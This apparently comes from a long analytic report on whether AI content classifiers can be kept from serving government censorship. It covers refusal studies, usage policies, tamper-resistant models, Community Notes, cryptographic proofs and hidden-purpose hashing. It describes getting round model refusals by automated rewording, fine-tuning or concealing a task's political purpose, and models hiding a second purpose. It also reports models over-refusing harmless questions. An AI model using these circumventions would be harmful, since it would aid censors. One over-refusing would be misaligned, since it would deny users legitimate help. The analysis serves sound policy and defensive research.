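The most telling result for classifiers came when Liu's team gave the four Chinese models the same requests, in Chinese, but asked them only to label how much each request involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi refused none of their 432 labelling tasks, and they correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Only Doubao, from ByteDance, refused any, turning down 62 of 432. A model that won't help a citizen organise a petition in Beijing may therefore still sort petitions for the police. The researchers presented the labelling as harmless and did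 not mention a censor, and a real censor could present it the same way.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish censorship from reasonable caution. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from censored tweets and half from topics sensitive in China, adapted to other countries. They gave these to seven models, then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked only whether the model could answer questions about them. They counted a refusal of this harmless question as censorship.

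GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the original prompts and 7.0% of the harmless ones. A DeepSeek model refused 25.8% and 11.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the Peer Review code, refused 63.1% and 26.7%. The researchers concluded that the Llama model actively applies censorship policies.

That conclusion seems too strong. The calculation left out the irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which were about 87% of Llama's replies to the harmless questions. Refusals were only 3.5% of all its replies. Even a genuine refusal of a harmless question may come from clumsy safety training rather than politics.

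The Oversight Board found signs that national speech laws affect models used elsewhere. It asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, but 14% of requests about five that don't, including Chile and the UK. The Board sent its requests from Australia, yet Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy.

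The Board couldn't determine the cause, and it warns that a model's explanation for refusing is unreliable. Some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that models also refuse to help people get round rules even when the rules are unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority.

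These refusals are poor evidence that a model has intent of its own. A refusal may reflect the model developer's policy, a government's demands on the developer, or an unintended effect of training, and the user usually can't tell which.

### Company rules and banned accounts

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using its models to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". According to Anthropic's *Updating our usage policy*, the ban applies in every country where the company allows its products.

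Anthropic's usage policy permits content moderation that doesn't serve a banned purpose. A platform could therefore use Claude to enforce its own rules, but might violate the policy by using Claude to find the same posts for a government ministry. The policy also lets Anthropic adjust its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. An earlier help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our usage policy*, stated that the bans on censorship and domestic surveillance would still apply to those customers.

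OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as law enforcement and national security without human review. In the earlier example, the government unit's staff searched a million flags for 10,000 opposition posts. The rule alone wouldn't stop that unit, because people made the final choice.

Some AI developers' rules could favour the censor. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all tell users not to break local laws. In a country that bans insults to the president, a satirist who asked a model for a rude poem could be breaking the developer's rules as well as the law.

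OpenAI has published several enforcement cases. IT Brew (2025) reports that it banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to help plan and advertise a social media monitoring tool said to be for a government client. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* adds that the tool would look for content that its operators considered extremist or that concerned ethnicity, religion or politics. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

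OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* lists surveillance and censorship among the uses of AI that OpenAI wants to help disrupt. But in both of the 2025 cases, OpenAI found no sign that the monitoring ran on its models. The people it caught and banned were using ChatGPT for paperwork and programming. These bans are useful mainly because they reveal plans that outsiders would otherwise never see. They don't show how many users avoided detection, or whether OpenAI acts as readily against governments that are allies or customers.

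### Should a company have a veto?

A model's refusal can do good because a security service may lack the engineers to replace the model, and even a delay could protect people during a protest. A refusal also puts the decision before someone outside the chain of command, a step the GRFC's process lacked.

But the same power lets a company block work that a democratic government has lawfully authorised. Suppose an electoral commission wants to find posts giving the wrong polling day and ask platforms to remove them. Anthropic's rule would allow this only if the company regarded it as moderation rather than censorship, and the voters who would benefit have no say in that decision.

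Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, relaying a report by Semafor, describes how officials at the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE have been frustrated by Anthropic's restrictions on using its AI for law enforcement, surveillance and censorship. In a separate dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. OpenAI, which has its own agreement with the Pentagon, argues in its principles for national security work that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

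OpenAI's principle works best where the institutions really are accountable. It offers little guidance on an elected government that uses lawful powers against its critics, as several governments described above have done. Hall sees merit in both positions. He wants models to be better at recognising what a system is for, and he wants democratic rules, regulation and contracts to determine what should follow.

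Competition weakens a company's veto, because a customer it refuses can try another company. This makes the veto less worrying as a corporate power, but also less effective against a censor. Refusal may also burden the wrong customers, because a small electoral commission that rents a chatbot would have more trouble replacing it than a security service with its own programmers.

### Open weights and narrow classifiers

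Refusal is weakest against a deployer that has its own copy of the model, because the developer can't see the deployer's requests or close its account. An engineer can try rewording a refused request. Liu's team used an automated search for alternative wordings and got the Chinese models to help with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English. The engineer can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Ball and Hackemann note that both methods can undo post-training.

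A deployer can also leave the political purpose out of the request. Sorting articles into "livelihood complaints" and "sports", as the leaked Chinese prompt did, looks like ordinary office work. A general-purpose model could label a few thousand posts this way, and the deployer could then train a small classifier on the labels and stop using the larger model.

The small classifier would have no way to object. CoPE, for example, can only return a 1 or a 0.

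## Can a classifier be built to resist retraining or capture?

Designers can try to make a classifier difficult to repurpose before they release it. They can limit what the tool does, make the model expensive to retrain, or divide the power to label among people who disagree with one another.

### Narrow tools

Suppose a charity wants to give newsrooms a hoax detector that would be of little use to an interior ministry. It could build in four restrictions:

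| Restriction | What a later censor would have to do | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories instead of a written policy | Gather new labels and retrain | Quick changes when the rules change |
| Matching only against published fact-checks | Add its own entries to the database | Any help with claims nobody has checked |
| No record of who wrote a post | Look up the author of each flagged post | The ability to spot networks of fake accounts |
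| No political topics | Find or train another classifier | Help with election hoaxes |

Fixed categories are most effective against a deployer without engineers. The charity's tool would provide no way to enter an instruction such as "flag any post that accuses the health ministry of dishonesty", which CoPE would accept. The inflexibility that made DynaGuard and Llama Guard worse at honest moderation would also hinder a censor who could change only the prompt.

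Matching posts to published fact-checks is narrower still, since a complaint about ambulances matches nothing until someone fact-checks it. The main drawback is delay. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites research on the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median institutional fact-check appeared four days after the false story. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) examines a similar system that searches Bluesky for claims that X users have already annotated. Some of the matching Bluesky posts went up before X users had approved a note, so the system would have had to label them retroactively.

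The weak point of a matching tool is its database, since a ministry could add its own entries. The charity could make the software accept only entries signed by named fact-checkers, but a ministry with the source code could delete that check.

Leaving out author information gives limited protection, because a public post normally shows which account published it. The government unit in the earlier example could still have found opposition supporters among its million flags by looking up the accounts. This restriction also conflicts with the behaviour-based approach of France's Viginum, which needs account data to look for fake accounts.

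It is hard to build a classifier that excludes politics. Software that skips political posts must first recognise them, and a censor could use the same component to find them. A developer could avoid this by training the model only on health hoaxes, but some health claims are also political, such as a claim that a minister hid vaccine deaths.

None of these restrictions controls the threshold for flagging or what the deployer does after a flag, so an official could still find critics among a health-hoax detector's false positives.

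### Self-destructing models

A deployer with engineers could get past fixed categories by fine-tuning the model. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed making this so difficult that an attacker might as well start from scratch. One use that worried them was an oppressive government adapting a language model to "identify dissidents".

They measure how much a released model helps an attacker who has *n* labelled examples:

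*E*(*n*) = best score from fine-tuning the released model − best score from fine-tuning a random one

The random model has the same structure but has learned nothing, and the attacker gets the same budget for trying different training settings on each. A model is self-destructing for a harmful task if *E* is zero or less while the model still does its permitted task well. The training method works as follows:

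1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps.
2. The software measures how well the copy now does that task.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that copies fine-tuned in this way would do worse, and so that the model does better at the permitted task.
4. It improves the attacker's settings, such as the size of each training step, to make the next attack stronger.
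5. It repeats the process, 50,000 times in the experiment.

The researchers also corrected the copy's outputs for reversed answers before scoring them. A model that gets every yes-or-no answer backwards can seem to have failed, but an attacker could simply reverse its answers.

The researchers tested the method on professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. The model was supposed to keep identifying occupations but become useless for identifying gender. At first, identifying gender was too easy to block, because even a model starting from random weights learned to do it with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The researchers made the task harder by replacing the pronouns with "they" and "their".

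After that change, the protected model did about as badly as a random one at identifying gender, even when the attacker tried 50 fine-tuning runs in each search, and regardless of how many examples the attacker had. It still identified occupations well. An older method, which removed information from the model without simulating an attack, had no apparent effect.

The demonstration was small, using one pair of tasks and a tiny language model, BERT-tiny. The pronoun problem also suggests that designers generally can't make a model hard to adapt to a task if an attacker can easily train one for it from scratch. Designers also need examples of whatever they want to block. To stop a model from learning to find dissidents, they would have to assemble a labelled collection of dissent, which would itself be useful to a censor. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data carries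 risks.

### Later attempts to prevent retraining

*SOPHON* (2024) similarly aimed to make fine-tuning a model for a restricted purpose at least as hard as training one from scratch. Earlier "non-transferable" models performed badly on restricted data when released, but fine-tuning them on a few examples was enough to make them perform well on it.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that the developer train only a small part of the network and keep secret which part it is. Anyone can run the released model, but fine-tuning it without that information tends to work poorly. The researchers report that this consistently reduced what unauthorised users gained from fine-tuning. It also lets the developer decide who may retrain the model, so a government could demand the information or buy the company that holds it.

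Protections against retraining have done poorly in independent tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of training examples or more, but the best defences in outside tests have resisted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

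*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model, at least one attack made it much more willing to help with harmful requests while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. One defence slightly reduced the worst result, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one.

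Those experiments removed a chatbot's refusals rather than teaching a classifier a new category. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence because its experiments included image classifiers. It tested four protective methods against attackers whose data or training settings differed from those the defenders had planned for. All four became much weaker, and in some cases the protected model relearned the forbidden ability as well as an unprotected one.

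A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material before a model trains on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models built this way resisted more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested. But according to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole scientific or technical fields and not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Recognising a complaint about a hospital takes little more than ordinary reading ability, which a classifier also needs for moderation.

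### Why these methods suit censorship badly

Blocking one task while preserving another is easiest when the two tasks depend on different features of the data. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, make this precise for linear models, the simplest kind. The speed of fine-tuning depends on a quantity called the condition number, *κ*. Roughly, it compares how strongly the data vary in their most variable direction with how strongly they vary in their least variable one, once the model has turned them into numbers. After *t* training steps, the squared distance from the best possible classifier is at most

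(1 − 1/*κ*)^*t*

times what it was at the start. If *κ* is 2, ten steps bring this limit down to about a thousandth. If *κ* is 1,000, the same reduction takes about 6,900 steps. A protected model should therefore have a high *κ* for the forbidden task and a low one for the permitted task. Zheng and colleagues show that no linear model can achieve both if the two sets of data vary in the same directions, in the same order of importance.

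False claims about a ministry and fair criticism of it mention the same people and events in much the same words. The earlier ambulance example is even worse for the designer, because the fact-checker and the press office label the same posts. In Zheng's linear setting, *κ* depends on the posts, not their labels, so it would be the same for both labellers. Anything that slowed training on the press office's labels would also affect training on the fact-checker's labels.

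Real classifiers aren't linear, so this doesn't prove that protection is impossible. Zheng's team also got good results on deeper image networks, although the four methods that Li and colleagues weakened included one based on the condition number. But deeper networks still have to learn both tasks from the same posts, and nobody seems to have shown that a model can learn to find false political claims while resisting being retrained to find true ones.

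A censor can also start from another model. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available. The same is true of self-destructing models. The people behind the Peer Review tool, for example, specified an ordinary version of Llama. Protection might help more in a language with few good models, since replacing the protected one would take more work. Even there, it wouldn't stop a deployer from redirecting a policy-steerable classifier, which requires no fine-tuning.

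### How Community Notes divides the power to label

Community Notes, which X developed and Meta has adapted, takes the decision away from any single labeller. Contributors rate one another's notes on misleading posts as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system then looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. It predicts each rating as

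*μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

*μ* is a general mean, and *i*(rater) is how generous that rater tends to be. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints, which X works out from past ratings instead of asking people about their politics. Their product is large when a rater and a note lean strongly the same way, so it accounts for partisan support. The remaining term, *i*(note), is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. X shows a note only if *i*(note) is at least 0.40, *f*(note) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several other checks.

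Suppose camp A sits at +0.5 on the line and camp B at −0.5, and *μ* + *i*(rater) is 0.2 for everyone. Two notes each get ten helpful ratings out of twelve:

| | Camp A | Camp B | *f*(note) | *i*(note) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 10 helpful | 2 not helpful | 1.00 | 0.30 | No |
| Note 2 | 6 helpful | 4 helpful, 2 not helpful | 0.33 | 0.63 | Yes |

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the raters' terms are fixed, finding the note's terms amounts to drawing the best straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope is *f*(note), and the line's height at the neutral point, minus 0.2 in this example, is *i*(note). For Note 1, the average rating is 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B, so the line's height at the neutral point is 0.5 and *i*(note) is 0.3. Another thousand helpful ratings from camp A would not change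 either term, because the line would still pass through the same two points.

The table leaves out a penalty in the real calculation that pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte estimates that the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. This would reduce Note 2's score to about 0.36, and the note would have to wait until it had about 16 ratings in similar proportions.

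Under this rule, a government's supporters can't get a note onto an accurate report by themselves. Even if they succeeded, readers could still see the report, since a note only adds context. But the rule also lets either camp block a note by withholding its support. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters suppressed helpful notes, so a governing party could probably protect a minister's false claim more easily than it could discredit a true report. *Community Notes* (2025) also points out that bridging does nothing about bias by omission.

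Bridging also depends on which disagreements the system can represent. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X places viewpoints on a single line "to avoid overfitting". If both main camps dislike a religious minority, their agreement on a note hostile to that minority would look like consensus. In a country where open critics have left the platform or stopped rating, the two camps might be rival groups of government supporters.

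### Coverage, speed and manipulation

X shows only 7.9% to 10% of notes, according to counts by Selvam and colleagues, Laprevotte, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). *Consensus Stability* also found that 30.2% of the notes shown later disappeared as more ratings came in. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes about 6% of its notes and that notes on X appear an average of 26 hours after the post. By then, most people who will ever see a misleading post have usually seen it.

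Many notes fail for lack of ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every main test except the score and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. The shortage is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* reports that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Since July 2025, X has let people submit AI-written notes, which adds to the number that humans must rate.

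The shortage is most serious for claims that are hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that contributors write notes on hard-to-check posts as often as on easy ones, but that those notes get fewer ratings and are less likely to appear. Raters seem to skip them, since the number of unhelpful ratings doesn't rise. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), which analysed a year of X's data, likewise concluded that the system is often slow and has trouble with polarising topics. Such topics cover many of the political claims on which people most distrust a government's verdict.

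Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. On past data, this system would have added 35,945 notes, which raters judged about as helpful as those that only X's current system published. But notes that both systems published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

Making notes easier to publish can also make them easier to manipulate. Selvam's team, which included four members of X's Community Notes staff, studied whether a coordinated group could fake agreement between opposing camps. In simulations on real data, fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores past the threshold. The simulations left out several of X's other safeguards, and nobody altered notes on the live site. X has since added a check that compares a note's overall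 score with its score among contributors X asked to rate it. This makes manipulation considerably harder, though a state that already employs people to post online could devote more resources to it than an ordinary prankster.

The company that runs the system remains a single point of control. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) studies the change of 28 February 2022, when Twitter (now X) replaced a simple majority rule with bridging. Under the old rule, both notes in the example would have appeared. The change was probably an improvement, but an owner could reverse it just as easily, or lower the threshold for notes on certain subjects. X publishes the code and data so that anyone can audit them, which makes a change easier to notice but doesn't give contributors any power to stop it.

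### Labelling services that users choose

Bluesky goes further by letting users choose their own labellers. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) explains that anyone can run or subscribe to a moderation service. The service attaches short labels to posts or accounts. According to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024), users decide what each label does, such as hiding a post or covering it with a warning. A ministry could set up a labeller and mark every critical post as false, but this would affect only its subscribers' feeds.

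The drawback is that people who enjoy a hoax can avoid any service that would flag it. The labels are also public, so a volunteer service that marked accounts as belonging to a protest movement would give the police a list of them, whatever its subscribers used the labels for.

User choice also has limits. The company's own moderation service applies by default, and users can't change the effects of a few labels, including one that hides a post and gives no option to view it. In 2024 the company ran the only AppView, the part of the network that assembles people's feeds.

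Governments can use this central point. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) identifies separate labellers that Bluesky runs to meet the legal demands of Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. Those for Germany, Turkey and Brazil have issued labels. Each labeller applies to users who connect from its country, and Bluesky gives them no setting to turn it off.

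## Can outsiders check what a deployed system flags?

Bluesky's labels are public, so anyone can count what its Turkish labeller marks. Most deployers publish far less. An outsider would have to check five things to know whether a classifier does what its deployer announced.

| Part of the system | How a deployer could abuse it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrain it on a ministry's labels | A fixed record of the weights, and of who supplied the labels |
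| Policy text | Add a sentence about criticism of the ministry | The exact text behind each decision |
| Threshold | Set a lower one for opposition accounts | The scores, or proof that one threshold applied to everyone |
| List of known items | Add a protest photograph | The entries, or signatures from people who have seen them |
| Action | Send the police instead of attaching a notice | Records from the people affected |

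If the deployer published the weights, policy and threshold, outsiders could run the classifier and compare results. But a company may want to protect a model it paid to build, and publishing the threshold helps people who spread hoaxes stay just under it. Cryptography can let outsiders check a decision while the model stays secret.

### From a commitment to a proof

The deployer first publishes a commitment, which is the short result of running the model file and a random number through a mathematical function. Nobody can find a second file that gives the same result, so the deployer can't swap models later. The result also reveals nothing about the file, a property that *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls hiding.

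A zero-knowledge proof then connects one decision to the commitment. It convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Write *W* for the weights, *P* for the policy, τ for the threshold and *r* for the random number. Checking a flag on a post *x* would work like this:

1. Before using the classifier, the deployer publishes *K* = Commit(*W*, *P*, τ; *r*), along with the policy and threshold in plain text.
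2. The classifier flags the post, and its author disputes the flag.
3. The deployer produces a proof that it knows a *W* and an *r* that match *K*, and that *W* gives *x* a score of at least τ under *P*.
4. The author, or anyone else, runs a checking program on *K*, the post, the verdict and the proof.

A checker can verify the calculation without repeating all of it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the deployer states that a table of weights *W* times another table *X* is *Y*. The checker can pick a random row of numbers *v* and compare *vY* with (*vW*)*X*, which takes far less work than the full multiplication. If *Y* is wrong, the two answers will almost certainly differ. The checker needs the weights for this version, but zero-knowledge systems use related random tests on weights that the checker never sees.

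The proof must cover more than the weights, since a deployer can change what a policy-steerable classifier flags by editing the policy alone. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment that also fixes hidden instructions and number formats. A deployer who secretly added a sentence to the policy then couldn't produce a valid proof under the old commitment.

### What a proof costs

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while language models use decimals and functions that are awkward to express as equations. So developers first convert the model to a whole-number version. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimate that proving could be more than 1,200 times slower without this step.

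Generating a proof still takes a lot of computation. *ZKTorch* (2025) tested BERT, an older language model that many text classifiers build on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured two other proof systems, zkLLM and DeepProve, in November 2026.

| System | Size of model | Input | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | 110 million parameters | 1 token | 880 seconds |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 256 tokens | 509 seconds |
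| zkLLM | 7 billion | 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because ZKTorch ran on ordinary processors and the zkLLM figure leaves out one-off setup. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size. But even the 34-second proof took 341 times as long as running the model. Song cites proof times for FlashProve, a newer system, that are 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process its input. That comparison suits a classifier like CoPE, because almost all of its work is processing input.

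At 34 seconds per proof, proving the verdicts on the 100 million posts in the earlier example would take about 39,000 machines running for a day. Proving only the 10,000 that the government unit pursued would take one machine about four days. A deployer could therefore probably prove the decisions that people dispute, but not every decision it makes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes such proof systems as early-stage infrastructure.

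Proving a random sample of the calculation costs less. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, split a model's run into parts, commit to the values passing between them, and prove only some parts. If *b* of *M* parts are wrong and the checker picks *s* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they proved five of 163 parts in 21 minutes. Two of those were the parts touching the input and the answer, which the method always checks. The other three came from the remaining 161, so a single wrong part would have had a 1.9% chance of discovery. With eight wrong parts and 20 samples, the chance rises to about 66%.

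An outside party has to choose the random sample, and only after the deployer has committed. Lim and Yong found that on the small model GPT-2, a cheat could otherwise try a new commitment every 12.5 milliseconds until the sample missed the faked part.

Converting a model to whole numbers can also change its output. In the same paper, the converted version of a small model produced the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. For a post close to the threshold, a platform might be able to prove only a verdict that differs from the one its live classifier gave. Song's design avoids this by checking samples of the original calculation, with a margin for rounding.

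### Valid proofs of unfair decisions

A valid proof shows that the deployer applied the announced rule to a post, but not that the rule is fair. A ministry could commit to the policy "flag any post that accuses the health ministry of dishonesty" and give a valid proof for every flag. It could also train a model on its press office's verdicts and commit to that model's weights.

Proofs would also have failed to expose the government unit that picked 10,000 opposition posts from a million flags, because the unit could have validly proved that the classifier flagged each one. To catch it, outsiders would have to see what happened to the flagged posts of government supporters. They could choose posts themselves and demand proof of the classifier's verdict on each, including posts on which the unit took no action. Those proofs would show only how the classifier scored the posts, so outsiders would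 also need separate records of whom officials pursued.

A second system running alongside the announced one is even harder to rule out. Song says explicitly that a proof shows the provider holds a record of a calculation that followed the rules, regardless of which machine did the work. The design is meant to deter companies from cheating to save money, since faking a record costs at least as much as honest work. A security service has a different motive. It could use a secret classifier to find critics, then run the announced one on their posts and publish proofs for the posts that both classifiers flagged.

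Political cheating can also involve very small changes. At its default settings, FlashProve-Next tolerates a provider that changes just under half of the tokens in a response. That is reasonable for catching a company that substitutes a cheaper model. But if a classifier writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then a verdict, changing the verdict alters only one token. A deployer could use stricter settings, with more computation, but no practical sample would reliably catch one changed token in 200, so the proof would need to check the verdict every time.

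### Lists of banned images

Matching against known images is the best-studied case. Software turns each picture into a perceptual hash, a list of numbers designed to be similar for near copies, and flags the picture if its hash is close enough to one in a database. Platforms have long used this method to find child sexual abuse material. The database has to stay secret, since sharing the images is a crime.

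Encrypted messaging prevents a platform from seeing the pictures people send, so some proposals move the matching onto people's phones. Apple proposed a system for iCloud photographs in 2021 and was widely criticized, partly out of fear that a government would add other pictures to the list. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes how the list's curator would send new versions to phones through ordinary software updates, so a list that contained only the intended pictures at launch might later include others.

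Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three checks that the public could run without seeing the list:

- Outside groups certify that they approve it. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation under encryption, child-safety groups would sign jointly, so no single group could approve a list alone.
- The service proves that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. A newspaper could ask about its photograph of a protest.
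- People whose pictures the system wrongly matched eventually find out, after a delay.

Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical and efficient, but accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it. *SoK* mentions another scheme that lets everyone verify that the list doesn't exceed an agreed length. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023), each phone checks the curators' signatures and a proof that all users have the same list at that moment. If a check fails, the phone treats the content as harmless. This would stop a government from secretly sending a different list to one journalist.

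### A hidden second purpose

A list that looks clean offers little assurance if someone has tampered with the model that computes the hashes. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained such models both to find copies of known images and to recognise one particular person in new photographs. They built ten, each with a different target, and compared them with ten ordinary models. The table gives medians.

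| Measure | Ordinary model | Model with a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at finding copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Recall at finding copies | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Recall on new photographs of the target | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Wrong matches per million pictures, whole system | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The second purpose barely changes the figures an auditor would normally check. The models also couldn't recognise anyone except their targets, so a general test for face recognition would find nothing.

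The researchers activated the hidden purpose by adding one entry to the database. They altered an image slightly so that it looked unchanged to a person but had nearly the same hash as the target's face. For the experiment, they used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. In a real attack, the entry would look like abuse material, and the groups certifying the list would presumably approve it.

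About half of the pictures that the attack's models matched to the target showed someone else, and results varied widely between targets. An auditor who had photographs of the target and thought to test them would discover the attack. Of Scheffler's three checks, delayed notification seems the most likely to expose it, because the target would eventually learn of matches on innocent photographs. A proof that the phone ran the committed model would not help, because the hidden purpose is built into that model.

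### What carries over to political text

Commitments and signatures work on any file. The charity in the previous section wanted its hoax detector to accept only entries signed by named fact-checkers, but a ministry with the source code could have deleted that requirement. If readers' phones checked the signatures, the ministry would have to change the software on every phone.

A list of fact-checks mostly doesn't need the secrecy that makes image lists so hard to check. Publishing a fact-check is legal, so a deployer can put the whole list online for critics to read.

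Approval by outside groups works less well for disinformation than for child-abuse material. Child-safety organisations can largely agree on what belongs on their list, and the law backs them. No comparable group has the trust of both a government and its opponents to decide which claims about a hospital are false. Where a ministry controls who counts as a fact-checker, the fact-checkers' signatures would be valid but wouldn't show that their approval was independent.

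Proving that something is absent from a list is also less useful for text than for photographs. A photograph remains recognisable when copied, but people can express an opinion in endless ways, and a trained classifier has no list of entries to search. Proof that it does not flag "the minister lied about the ambulances" does not show that it will also allow "ask the minister where the ambulance money went".

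Jain's team tested only images. A text model could plausibly have a hidden purpose too, such as flagging one campaign's slogans, and still score normally on standard tests. Most censors would have little need for such a model, though, because they could write a vague policy and apply it selectively.

### Predicting what governments had withheld

Outsiders can also study a system's results without the deployer's cooperation. Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, trained models to predict which tweets Twitter had withheld in five countries, often after government orders. The English-language tweets came from a 1% sample of Twitter between 2011 and July 2020, and the data recorded where each one was withheld. The table shows the best score from any of seven trained models for each country.

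| Country | Withheld tweets | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 39,447 | 94.5% |
| Turkey | 37,243 | 92.0% |
| France | 36,197 | 95.5% |
| India | 5,028 | 86.6% |
| Russia | 4,669 | 85.6% |

General chatbots did much worse without training on these examples. GPT-4o got 53% right overall, from 36% for France to 80% for Turkey. The pattern of withholding was therefore hard to guess from general knowledge, though models could learn it from past cases.

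The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini sort the withheld tweets by type. Harmful content, such as racism and hate speech, was the largest group in Germany and France, while political speech was the largest in India and Turkey. Russia had the highest shares of commercial material, such as gambling adverts, and of posts that fitted no category. These results support the view that Turkey and India used withholding against political speech more than Germany and France did, at least among tweets in English.

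The high scores are hard to interpret. Some of the withheld tweets look innocent, including one hidden in Russia about how even the dogs in Brazil are good at football. Twitter had most likely withheld whole accounts, including their harmless posts. If so, a model could score well by learning what those accounts usually talked about. The words that most influenced predictions for Germany and France included references to the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, which are hard to connect with German or French law.

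Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that English tweets may miss much of the local debate in Turkey, Russia and India. Users had also deleted some tweets before the team could collect them. Language models wrote explanations of why tweets were withheld, and human evaluators rated the best model's explanations 3.64 out of 5 for helpfulness. But the evaluators didn't have the withholding orders, so they could have rated a wrong explanation as helpful.

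A model that accurately predicts what Turkey withholds could also help Turkey find more to withhold, and the researchers warn against using their work for repression.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a post must tell the user why. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy of that explanation to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each record lists the type of restriction, the law or platform rule behind it, the countries affected, and whether software detected the post or made the decision.

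The Digital Services Act's database covers several of the items in the table at the start of this section, but the quality of its data is uneven. In *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with X the worst case. They also blamed the database's design, which didn't suit everything that platforms had to report. Later records may be better.

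The database also omits the posts. A researcher can count the items a platform removed for harming elections but can't read them to see whether they were hoaxes or complaints. The stated reason can also mislead, since a post that a ministry wanted removed may be listed as a breach of Meta's own rules.

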